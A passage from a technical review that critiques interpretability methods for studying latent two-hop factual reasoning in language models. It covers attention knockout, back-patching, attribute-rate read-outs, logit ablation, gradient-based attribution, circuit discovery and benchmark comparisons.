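| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 90%, layer 29.1 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 97%, layer 11.9 | 66% / 56% |
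| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 94%, layer 11.2 | 63% / 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at the subject before the answer appeared at the last position. The model's output word became the top word in an MLP or attention update much later, at around layer 25 in LLaMA 2 7B. MLPs promoted this word more often than attention did in all six models, whereas Geva and colleagues emphasised attention in explaining how models extract single facts.

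### What the blocked connection shows

Biran and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject's last token, in windows of seven layers. For questions the model had answered correctly, they counted a window as critical if blocking it made the model stop giving the right answer. They also checked whether Patchscopes could find John Lennon at the last position, and whether his name was the top word in any attention or MLP update there. If at least one of the three tests was positive, they concluded that information had passed from the subject to the last position. At least one test was positive for 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

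They give no separate figure for knockout, so it is unclear how often blocking this connection destroyed the answer, or in which layers. In LLaMA 2 7B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last position in 41% of correct questions, and the combined share was 86%, so knockout and the word projections must account for at least 45% of the questions. In Pythia 6.9B, where Patchscopes succeeded in 75% of cases, that minimum is about 21%.

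A positive knockout result was also almost inevitable in prompts of this form. The screen removed questions that the model could answer without the subject, and only "is" follows "Imagine", so the information has to pass directly from the subject to the last position in some layer, whichever route the model uses. The useful part of the result is therefore which layer this happens in, and the combined figures make that less clear.

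Another problem with the comparison is that failed questions were judged by a looser criterion. The model had no correct answer to lose, so any change in the generated text counted as an effect of knockout. In five of the six models, the combined measure detected a transfer earlier in failed questions than in correct ones, for example at layer 8.1 instead of 12.8 in LLaMA 2 7B. Biran and colleagues suggest that information may leave the subject too early when the model fails. But the looser criterion could produce the same difference, because a small disturbance is enough to change a few words of a wrong answer.

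They infer from these results that early layers resolve the first hop at the subject, middle layers carry the result to the last position, and later layers resolve the second hop there. If so, a model could fail because the second hop starts in layers that no longer hold the fact it needs. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 in failed questions, compared with 8.9 in correct ones, which fits this explanation. But the difference was only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

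The order of events also fits the by-product model. Geva and colleagues found that models extract even single facts in their upper layers, so a direct link from Imagine to Yoko Ono would probably also produce the answer late. In LLaMA 3 70B, the whole sequence takes 3.6 of 80 layers on average, about half the width of the knockout window. In three of the six models, the answer became decodable at the last position before the bridge entity did. In LLaMA 3 70B, this happened at layer 30.7 for the answer and 35.2 for the bridge entity. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they do not establish the order in any single case, but they give little support to the idea that the model first copies John Lennon to the last position and then looks up his spouse. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that reversals are more frequent in questions with more hops.

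### Back-patching

If the second hop starts too late, the model might succeed if it had more layers left. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and record the vector at one position in a source layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, and put the recorded vector into the same position at an earlier target layer.
3. Let the remaining layers process it and generate the answer.

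They did this once for the subject's last token and once for the last position of the prompt. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position. A question counted as corrected if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer, so these figures show how often back-patching works when someone who already knows the answer chooses the best pair for each question. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions.

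A model with 32 layers has 496 possible layer pairs. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of failed questions would count as corrected. This calculation shows why the accident rate matters, but it doesn't estimate the true rate, because neighbouring pairs are far from independent. Biran and colleagues could have measured the rate by inserting vectors from unrelated questions, but they report no such control. They do report that back-patching kept 100% of the correct questions correct, but a question counts towards this figure if just one pair succeeds, so the result does not show that a typical back-patch is harmless.

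Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, fixed the pair of layers in advance, copying vectors from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B, and trained a classifier to choose the positions. Accuracy on 1,024 two-hop questions rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, compared with 27.44% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The classifier ended up patching almost every position except the first token, so the gain came from repeating layers across nearly the whole prompt and is little evidence about the role of the subject or the last position. They also seem to have trained the classifier on patches of the same 1,024 questions, which may have inflated the gain. The failures here include questions whose separate facts the model did not know, so the result is not directly comparable with the 41% and 42% that Biran and colleagues found for the same model. Still, it suggests that much of the success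 of back-patching depends on choosing the layers afterwards.

Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, included the missing control in an experiment on a different kind of model. They studied two Ouro models, which pass the text through the same stack of layers four times. They copied the last position's attention queries, the vectors that help determine which positions each head attends to, from the third pass into the first, using the same layers and positions for every question. This corrected 90% and 97% of the questions that the two models got wrong after one pass and right after three. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about the rate expected from guessing among four candidates. In two ordinary transformers, moving queries from deeper to shallower layers had little effect. But Mu and Wang supplied the facts in the prompt ("Bob has box D") and moved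 only queries, so their result does not show whether back-patching whole vectors on recalled facts would also depend on using vectors from the same question.

Even a well-controlled back-patch would show only that the later vector is enough to produce the answer when combined with the rest of the prompt and the layers above the target. At the subject's position, the extra layers could be helping the model use either John Lennon or the direct link from the song to Yoko Ono.

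At the last position, the vector may already contain the answer. Successful patches there came mainly from upper source layers, and Patchscopes found the correct answer at that position in 33% to 65% of failed questions. Copying such a vector to a lower layer might simply strengthen an answer that was losing to a competitor. Liu and colleagues similarly propose that back-patching strengthens the early recall of the answer at the last position and that knockout weakens it. They are interpreting published results and ran no new back-patching experiment, but those results do not rule out their explanation.

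*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives more direct evidence that later layers can lack the second hop. It studies an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. If the model had seen that fact only on its own, it failed, even though it knew the fact and represented the bridge entity correctly. Training only the upper layers to apply single facts to internal vectors, with no further two-hop questions, substantially improved performance on the failing questions. Sharing weights between the lower and upper halves and running the model twice also worked. Unlike back-patching, these experiments locate the missing ability by supplying it. However, they used a small model and artificial facts, and large pretrained models may fail for other reasons.

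### The same knockout on latent reasoning and shortcuts

Biran and colleagues removed suspected shortcuts before their analysis, so their study cannot show what knockout looks like when a shortcut produces the answer. Yang and colleagues kept the shortcuts as a comparison group. They used questions such as "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", in which France is the bridge entity and Paris the answer. For LLaMA 2 7B, they started with 4,728 questions and put 1,878 in the shortcut group:

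- 1,018 that the model still answered correctly with the first relation masked.
- 728 that it still answered correctly with the subject masked.
- 132 whose answer changed when they replaced words with synonyms, which they took as a sign that the model had memorised the phrase.

The latent group has only 328 questions. Each has a single correct answer and showed no sign of a shortcut. The model also knew the separate facts behind each question and named the expected bridge entity when asked to write out its reasoning. The other 2,522 questions belong to neither group.

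Yang and colleagues then blocked attention from the last position, in windows of seven layers for LLaMA 2 7B and ten for LLaMA 2 13B. In both groups, blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 40% to 50% at the peak, which was in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking all the non-subject positions together had about the same peak effect. But blocking either relation alone had little effect or what they call a negative one, which apparently means the answer became more likely.

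The chain and by-product models both predict this similarity, because knockout removes whatever the last position reads from "Eiffel Tower". That is information about France if the model composes the two facts, or a learned association with Paris if it takes a shortcut. The experiment shows that the answer depends on information from the subject position, but not whether that information is about the bridge entity.

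The shortcut group also combines three kinds of shortcut. In 728 of its questions, or 39%, the model could find the answer without the subject, so blocking the subject should matter less there. If blocking had no effect on those questions, the probability would have to fall by 65% to 82% in the rest to give an average drop of 40% to 50%. Separate curves for each kind would be more informative than the average.

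Blocking the relations has a weak effect, but this does not mean that the model ignored them, since asking for the official language instead of the capital would change the answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that redundancy among attention heads explains the result. Another possible explanation is that both relations come before "Eiffel Tower", so the subject's vector may already reflect them. The large effect of blocking all non-subject positions might come partly from masking the first token, or from blocking information about the subject that was copied to "is located".

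The shortcut curve does turn at a slightly earlier layer. This is plausible, because a direct association is available as soon as the subject's vector contains it, while a model that composes must work out France first. Timing might therefore help to separate the two routes, but the published curves are too coarse to do it. They average over whole groups, and each point covers at least seven layers, which makes a slight shift hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues also do not test whether timing predicts which group an individual question belongs to.

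The groups also contain different kinds of questions. The answer is a city in 18.3% of the shortcut questions and 9.7% of the latent ones, and a model may retrieve some types of answer earlier than others whichever route it uses. The masking tests also tend to select familiar answers. To find out whether timing is useful, researchers would need to match the groups for relations and how common the answers are, then predict the labels of questions they had not used to choose the cut-off.

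### Attribute rate and its ratio

Since knockout did not separate the groups, Yang and colleagues decoded the subject's vector. They converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for every word or fragment in the vocabulary, a read-out known as the logit lens, and took the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens. For each entity, they also collected words from Wikipedia passages about it, leaving out common words and fragments. If T is the set of decoded tokens and W(e) the set of words for entity e, the attribute rate is

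AR(e) = |T ∩ W(e)| / |T|.

For example, if 580 of the 1,000 tokens appear in the passages about France, AR(France) is 58%. They then computed log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer)) near the layers where the knockout curves turn, and classified a question as latent reasoning if the result was above 0 and as a shortcut otherwise. The table shows the average rates for LLaMA 2 7B. The last column was calculated for this report from those averages, using the natural logarithm.

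| Questions | AR(subject) | AR(bridge) | AR(answer) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut group | 48% | 5% | 35% | −1.95 |
| Latent group | 53% | 58% | 38% | 0.42 |
| Latent group, subject replaced | 28% | 15% | 25% | −0.51 |
| Latent group, after fine-tuning towards shortcuts | 57% | 27% | 37% | −0.32 |

Across eight models, the ratio gave the expected label for 89.4% to 92.1% of shortcut questions and 85.8% to 89.0% of latent ones. These figures look less impressive given the group sizes. LLaMA 2 7B has 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 latent ones, so a rule that called every question a shortcut would be right 85% of the time. The ratio correctly labels about 288 of the latent questions, but it also labels about 182 of the shortcuts as latent, so only 61% of the questions it labels as latent are in the latent group.

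Accuracy here also means agreement with the filters, which can be wrong. If the word "country" is masked in the question about the Eiffel Tower, the model could still infer it from "capital city", recall France and answer "Paris". The question would then go into the shortcut group even though the model had used the bridge entity. More than half of the shortcuts (1,018 of 1,878) came from this test.

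Written reasoning is an unreliable label too. A model that writes "The Eiffel Tower is in France, and the capital of France is Paris" can take those steps, but it may still answer by another route when it writes nothing down. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the written and unwritten routes may differ. Their comparison is also partly circular, because they required the model to recall and write the bridge entity only in the latent group. The shortcut group may include questions whose bridge entity the model cannot recall, and the vectors for those questions would contain fewer related words whatever route the model used. Applying the same requirement to both groups would show how much of the difference between 58% and 5% comes from this selection.

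Other definitions of a shortcut would produce different groups. Liu and colleagues use the term for a correct two-hop answer from a model that fails on at least one of the separate facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) attributes shortcuts to the training data, where the answer may often appear with the subject or the relation. Labels based on counts of these co-occurrences would test the ratio more independently, because the counts do not depend on how the model responds to masked prompts or on what it writes.

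The attribute rate is a read-out, although Yang and colleagues sometimes call it an attribution. An attribution score assigns part of the model's output to an input or component, whereas the attribute rate depends only on the vector at the subject and a list of words. Two networks with the same vector there would have the same attribute rate, even if only one used France to reach "Paris". The attribute rate also measures association with a topic more than the presence of one entity. For example, the decoded words for the Eiffel Tower included "Seine", which probably appears in passages about the tower, Paris and France.

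The two interventions in the table test whether the ratio changes when it should. When Yang and colleagues replaced the subject, for instance the Eiffel Tower with Big Ben, words related to the original bridge entity became much rarer. This confirms that the attribute rate tracks what the vector encodes, but the by-product model predicts the same change. When they fine-tuned the model on questions followed directly by their answers, AR(bridge) fell from 58% to 27% and AR(answer) hardly changed. This result is more interesting because the training was meant to encourage shortcuts, but they did not check separately that the fine-tuned model had stopped using the bridge entity.

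Yang and colleagues also tested whether the ratio is related to behaviour, by adding a false statement about the first hop to the prompts of questions that LLaMA 2 7B had answered correctly. Among the answers that changed, 46% had a positive ratio, compared with 23% of those that stayed the same. (The paper swaps these two groups in places, but its definitions and examples support this reading.) A model that relies on the bridge entity should be easier to mislead about it, so this is weak evidence that the ratio is related to bridge use. It is weak because more than half of the answers that changed had a negative ratio, and because a model may treat a statement in the prompt differently from a fact that it recalls.

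### Logit ablation

Finding words related to the bridge entity does not show that the model uses them, so Yang and colleagues added an intervention they call logit ablation. They converted the subject's vector into word scores, lowered the scores of words related to the bridge entity but not to the subject, and slightly raised those of subject-related words. They then converted the scores back into a vector and let the model continue. This made the answer substantially less likely, though the effect was smaller in LLaMA 2 13B than in the 7B model. They conclude that information related to the bridge entity plays a decisive role in producing the answer.

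They report this experiment only for the latent group. The conclusion requires a comparison with shortcut questions, because lowering several hundred scores at the subject might make the answer less likely however the model reached it. If the effect on shortcut questions were similar, the drop in the latent group would not be evidence that the bridge entity is a mediator.

Another problem is that the chosen words may include the answer. One of their examples is a question about the primary language of the country where Machu Picchu is located, so Peru is the bridge entity and "Spanish" is the answer. "Spanish" very probably appears in passages about Peru. If it does not appear in the passages about Machu Picchu, it counts as a bridge-related word, and the operation directly lowers the answer's score.

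The conversion back into a vector can lower that score even when "Spanish" is not on the list. A vector in LLaMA 2 7B has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so most combinations of scores do not correspond to any possible vector. Yang and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which finds the vector whose scores come closest overall. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the vocabulary had three words, with the directions (1, 0) for "Peru", (0.8, 0.6) for "Spanish" and (0, 1) for "temple". If an experimenter lowers the score of "Peru" by 1 and converts the result back, the scores of the new vector differ from the original ones as follows:

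| Word | Intended change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | −1 | −0.68 |
| Spanish | 0 | −0.40 |
| temple | 0 | +0.24 |

The operation removes part of the answer because "Peru" and "Spanish" have similar directions. In a model with a direct link from Machu Picchu to "Spanish", the answer could become less likely even if Peru had no causal role.

Running logit ablation on the shortcut group would help, but the subject's vectors there contain few words related to the bridge entity, so a smaller effect could reflect a smaller change. Researchers could also lower the scores of an equal number of words related to Bolivia, where Spanish is also widely spoken, and adjust the size of the change so that "Spanish" loses as much at the subject as in the original experiment. If the answer's probability fell much further when they removed the words related to Peru, the loss of "Spanish" at the subject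 could not explain the difference.

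## Gradient-based attribution scores

Knockout and logit ablation require a new run of the model for every change tested. GPT-2 Large has 720 attention heads and 36 MLPs, so removing them one at a time takes 756 runs per question, and testing every connection between them takes far more. Gradients can estimate the effects of these changes with less computation. The gradient of the answer's score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives this rate for every number in the network.

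Experimenters usually want to know the effect of a large change, such as removing a token. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the change gives the correct effect if the score changes at a constant rate. In a neural network the rate generally varies, and the methods below differ partly in how they deal with this.

### Scores for tokens

The simplest method is gradient times input. If a token's embedding has the entries e_1 to e_d, and F is the output measure, such as the logit of "Yoko Ono", the token's score is

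Σ_i e_i × ∂F/∂e_i.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this score is a first-order approximation with an implicit reference of zeros. It estimates how much replacing the token's embedding with zeros would lower F.

The estimate fails when F has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although setting x to 0 would lower the function from 1 to 0. Their alternative, integrated gradients, uses the gradient at many points instead of one:

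1. Choose a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of the signal, such as an embedding of zeros.
2. Form a series of blends x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1.
3. Compute the gradient at each blend and average the results.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

As a formula, the score of entry i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

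Integrated gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If "Yoko Ono" has a probability of 0.50 for the full prompt and 0.01 for the baseline, the scores of all the tokens sum to 0.49. Gradient times input scores do not necessarily add up to this difference. Integrated gradients move all the tokens from the baseline to their actual values together and divide the effect of that joint change among them, so a token's score does not correspond to the effect of removing that token alone.

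Both methods attribute the output to tokens in the prompt, and none of those tokens names the bridge entity, John Lennon. A high score for "Imagine" is equally consistent with latent two-hop reasoning and a shortcut, since both start from the song title. To learn anything about the bridge entity, researchers have to apply the same calculations to the network's internal activations.

### When either signal is enough

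In the either-route model, A = min(1, B + S). The subject signal S and the bridge signal B are both 1 in the intact run, so their sum is 2 and A is capped at 1. A small change in either signal leaves A unchanged, so both gradients are 0, and gradient times input gives each signal a score of 0.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero raises both signals together, and at blend α their sum is 2α. A rises at a rate of 1 with respect to each signal while α is below 0.5, and is flat above that. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and each signal receives a score of 0.5.

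| Measure | S | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | Would a slight change in one signal change A? |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the rise in A belongs to each signal if both grow together? |
| Removing one signal | 0 | 0 | Does A fall if the other signal stays? |
| Inserting one signal, starting from none | 1 | 1 | Is one signal enough? |
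| Removing both signals | 1 jointly | 1 jointly | Does A need at least one of them? |

Shrikumar and colleagues use essentially the same network to argue that both gradients and single removals fail to model saturation. Whether this is a failure depends on the question being asked. The score of 0 for B correctly estimates the effect of removing B alone but, like a single removal, does not rule out that John Lennon could have produced the answer.

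Gradient times input gives a wrong estimate for the subject as a whole. Both signals come from the word "Imagine", so A = min(1, 2s), where s is the strength of that word. At s = 1 the gradient is 0, so the estimate is also 0, but removing the word lowers A from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients give the word a score of 1, which is correct.

A score of 0.5 for B is ambiguous too, because integrated gradients also give B that score in the shared model, where removing B halves the answer's score. But integrated gradients give B a score of 0 in the by-product model, which single removal cannot distinguish from the either-route model. Together, the two methods identify all four small models, provided the experimenter can isolate B.

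Integrated gradients can also give a score of 0 to a signal the answer needs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x_1, x_2) with x_1 = 1, x_2 = 3 and a baseline of zero. Suppose x_1 is the bridge signal and x_2 is the "spouse" signal. The bridge signal is smaller at every point between the baseline and the input, so it receives the full score of 1 and the "spouse" signal receives 0, although removing either one would reduce the output to 0. The Shapley method, which averages over every order in which the signals could be added, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

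### Scores for components and connections

Attribution patching applies the gradient to a component such as an attention head. It approximates activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces the component's output with its output from another run:

1. Run the original prompt and a second prompt, such as one that names a different song, and record the output of every component.
2. Choose an output measure m, usually the difference between two logits, and compute its gradient with respect to every component's output in the original run.
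3. For each component c, multiply the change in its output by the gradient: (a′_c − a_c) · ∇m.

Here a_c is the component's output in the original run and a′_c is its output in the run on the second song. The dot product combines all the entries of the vector into one number. A large negative score means that replacing a_c with a′_c would, by this estimate, make the model favour "Yoko Ono" much less.

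The attribution score depends on which run supplies the gradient. In the either-route model, both signals have a gradient of 0 in the intact run, so both score 0. In a run on a different song, both signals are 0 and both gradients are 1, so each signal scores 1 when restored. The scores of 0 correctly estimate the effect of removing either signal, and the scores of 1 the effect of inserting either one, but a reader could mistake them for contradictory findings about the bridge entity.

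Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection between two components. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a later component v receives the sum of everything written before it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the score for the connection from u to v as (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L, where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u in the two runs and ∇_v L is the gradient of the output measure L with respect to the input of v. The score approximates the effect on L of changing what v receives from u while every other component still receives u's original output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) sorts the connections by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k as the circuit.

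EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, addresses the problem of zero gradients. It averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

φ(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(blend k).

This version subtracts the second run's output from the original, so a positive score means that the original signal raises L. Studies often use only five blends, while Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 gradient calculations for integrated gradients. In the either-route model, blends at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 give gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each signal scores 0.4 instead of 0.5 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1.

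More blends do not remove every error. For example, an internal signal might grow as B = α² as the prompt moves steadily from the second version (α = 0) to the original (α = 1). If A = B², the average gradient of A with respect to B is 2/3. B changes by 1, so the score is 2/3, but restoring B raises A by 1. The variant EAP-IG-activations avoids this error by blending the internal outputs directly, though it takes more computation.

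| Method | What receives the score | Intervention it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | A token | Replacing its embedding with zeros |
| Integrated gradients | A token | None on a single token; divides the effect of changing them all |
| Attribution patching | A component | Replacing its output with that from another run |
| EAP | A connection | Replacing what one component passes to another |
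| EAP-IG | A connection | The same as EAP, with the gradient averaged over blended prompts |

Attention heads are a common source of error in gradient-based scores. Suppose a head gives "Imagine" 99% of its attention, and patching lowers the underlying attention score by 10. The weight on "Imagine" falls to about 0.4%, but using the gradient at the starting point would give about 89%, because the softmax is nearly flat there. *AtP* (2024) identifies such saturated attention as a cause of false negatives, which are components that matter but score close to zero. It corrects for this by recomputing the softmax exactly before using gradients for the rest of the network. The paper also finds false negatives where large positive and negative effects cancel out.

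### Baselines and output measures

Every score based on a difference depends on the choice of comparison. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used either the expected frequency of each letter or an average over shuffled versions of the same sequence.

In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", replacing "Imagine" with a song by another artist changes the song, the performer and the spouse. A head that carries any of these can receive a high score, so a high score doesn't identify which one it carries. Replacing "Imagine" with "Jealous Guy", another John Lennon song, changes only the song. A head that carries only the performer would have the same output for both prompts and score 0, even in the chain model, where the answer depends entirely on the performer. Replacing the title's embedding with zeros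 removes everything about the word, including the fact that it is a title, and may put the network in a state that no real prompt produces.

The output measure matters as much. Suppose that restoring three components changes the logits as follows. (The numbers are made up.)

| Component | Yoko Ono | John Lennon | Linda McCartney | Answer minus bridge | Answer minus other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
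| Head that supplies the performer | +1 | +4 | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| MLP that retrieves the spouse | +2 | 0 | +0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| MLP that suppresses the performer's name | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | +2.5 | 0 |

If the measure contrasts the answer, "Yoko Ono", with the bridge entity, John Lennon, the head that supplies the bridge entity has the largest absolute score, but the score is negative. The head appears to work against the answer, although it raises the answer's logit. If the measure contrasts the answer with Linda McCartney instead, the same head has a positive score and ranks second, while the component that suppresses Lennon's name drops to 0. The first contrast finds components that affect whether the model favours the bridge entity or the answer, and the second finds those that favour this spouse over another. Neither isolates the use of the bridge entity, but a researcher who looked only at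 positive scores under the first contrast would discard the head that supplies it.

Plain gradients do not work for some measures, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. It is 0 in the original run and cannot be negative, so it is at its minimum there and every gradient is 0. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* therefore uses other measures. EAP-IG avoids the problem by using gradients from blended prompts, where they are not zero.

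### Circuits for two-hop questions

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, computed EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 Large for 100 randomly chosen two-hop questions from MQuAKE, a knowledge-editing dataset. To answer one of their prompts, the model must name the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football coach, is a citizen. The comparison prompt replaces him with Lionel Messi, which changes the bridge entity from Portugal to Argentina and the answer from Marcelo de Sousa to Javier Milei. They used five blends and ranked connections by the absolute value of their scores.

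When they added up the scores for each component, they found high scores in three ranges of the network's 36 layers. MLPs dominated in layers 0 to 10, which they interpret as the retrieval of the first fact. Another group of MLPs scored highly around layers 17 to 22, "possibly suggesting processing during compositional inference", and both heads and MLPs scored highly in layers 29 to 35.

This pattern is compatible with latent two-hop reasoning, but a shortcut could produce a similar one if early MLPs add facts about Fernando Santos and late layers output a name associated with him. The scores measure sensitivity to a change that affects the subject, bridge entity and answer together, so high scores around layer 20 do not show that those MLPs process Portugal. The sample description also doesn't mention filtering for questions that GPT-2 Large answered correctly.

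A comparison with single facts would show whether the middle group is specific to two-hop questions. Zhao and colleagues report one such comparison, between the chain from the game Crysis 2 to its developer Crytek to the answer "English" and the single fact linking Crytek to English. Components that appeared only in the two-hop circuit were concentrated in the middle and late layers. But the single-fact prompt names Crytek, so these extra components could be involved in identifying the developer, handling a longer prompt or processing some other difference between the two inputs.

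They also tested heads by intervening on them, restoring each head's output in a run on the comparison prompt and measuring how much of the original preference returned. Of the 54 heads with an effect of at least 1%, 14 mainly helped the model produce the bridge entity, 9 mainly helped with the final answer and 31 helped with both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge group and 31 for the answer group. However, they measured the bridge effect on a prompt that asks for the bridge entity directly. A head that helps GPT-2 Large output "Portugal" when asked for a country may do nothing with Portugal when the question is about its head of state. The eight-layer gap is evidence that the model produces the two entities with partly different heads, but it isn't evidence that the earlier heads pass the bridge entity to the later ones.

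Editing results give the circuits some support. Zhao and colleagues changed facts by training only the modules in each circuit, and the edited model answered 67.7% of multi-hop questions correctly in a 1,000-case test. Accuracy was 15.1% after training an equal number of random connections and 39.3% after training the whole network. The circuits evidently identify modules worth training, but a module can be a good place to install a new fact even if it did not carry the old bridge entity.

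Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, used attribution patching to study why a model answers a two-hop question in English but fails on its translation. They translated Biran and colleagues' full set of questions into seven languages. To find circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they used 100 questions per language. They measured the output as a difference in logits and took the gradient from the run that fails. They first scored the components that affect the output, then worked backwards to the components that affect those.

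Seven of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. The model has 784 heads, so four random selections of ten would almost never share even one. To check the scores, Sun and colleagues removed the 40 highest-scoring heads. Accuracy fell from 87% to almost zero, while removing random heads had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the scores identify heads the model needs for these questions. It doesn't show that these heads are specific to two-hop reasoning, because heads that read the subject would presumably be just as necessary for single facts.

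Sun and colleagues attribute a typical failure to the model choosing the wrong bridge entity. In their account, when asked in Italian for the capital of Anna Faris's country, the model goes through Canada instead of the United States and answers "Toronto". But a correct second hop from Canada would produce "Ottawa".

Their training results also suggest that the scores are less selective than the removal test implies. Training the top 40 heads on Japanese examples raised average accuracy across eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%. Training a group labelled "Bottom-100", presumably the 100 lowest-scoring heads, raised it to 17.6%, about two-thirds as large a gain. If the ranking took signs into account, this group may include heads with strong negative effects, which would make the result less surprising.

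### When the facts are in the prompt

Token attribution can score the bridge entity directly if the prompt names it. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents, which could be in different languages, and a question that needs both. Their main model was Gemma-3-27B-Instruct. In one example, the question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second says that she was chief of protocol.

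Meng and colleagues also asked the two sub-questions separately. In the mixed-language cases, the model failed to name the bridge entity but answered the second sub-question correctly for 12% of the two-hop questions it got right in English and 33% of those it got right in Chinese. They call these cases unfaithful because the model answered the full question correctly without answering both sub-questions correctly.

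To see whether the model still used the first document, they applied input erasure, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the correct answer's probability. This is an intervention on the input and needs no gradient. They summed the changes for each document and calculated the first document's share of the total. For English questions, that share was at least a third, and in most language combinations it was higher when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly.

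The result implies that the model can fail the first sub-question without ignoring the first document. Words in that document still affected the answer, and their share of the total effect was often larger in those cases. In the experiment on distracting documents, adding documents on topics close to the first one lowered performance more than adding unrelated ones, which supports the same conclusion.

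Scores summed over a whole document don't show that the model used Shirley Temple as a mediator. The first document also contains the film title and other details, any of which could have helped the model find the relevant part of the second document. Meng and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities by reporting separate scores for the bridge entity's name and the rest of the document.

A document's share can also rise without its effect growing. If removing tokens causes a drop of 0.2 for the first document and 0.4 for the second, the first document's share is 33%. If the drop for the second were only 0.2, the first document's share would be 50%, though its effect would be the same. Meng and colleagues had also discarded any questions that the models could answer with one document missing, which almost guaranteed some influence. They applied this filter to the English versions,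 before translation.

Removing one token at a time can also underestimate the effect of a repeated name. If "Shirley Temple" appears twice and one mention is enough to produce the answer, removing either one changes little, as in the either-route model.

Failing the sub-question is also ambiguous evidence. A model may represent Shirley Temple while answering the two-hop question and still fail to name her when asked, perhaps because it answers in the wrong language, an error that Meng and colleagues found more often with Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions. So the model may have used the bridge entity even in the unfaithful cases, although the attribution scores do not show that it did. The results also do not carry over to recalled facts, because the question about Imagine does not name John Lennon and so has no token for him that could be erased.

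### Comparison with real interventions

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same models and tasks. For circuits, they keep the highest-scoring connections, replace the signal on all the others with the one from a different prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour survives:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)).

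Here m is a difference in logits, and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. When f is 1, the circuit gives the correct answer the same logit advantage as the full model does. They repeat this for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections and calculate the average distance of f from 1, so lower values are better.

The table shows four of the test cases. In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The last row comes from a later competition on the same benchmark.

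| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
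| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |

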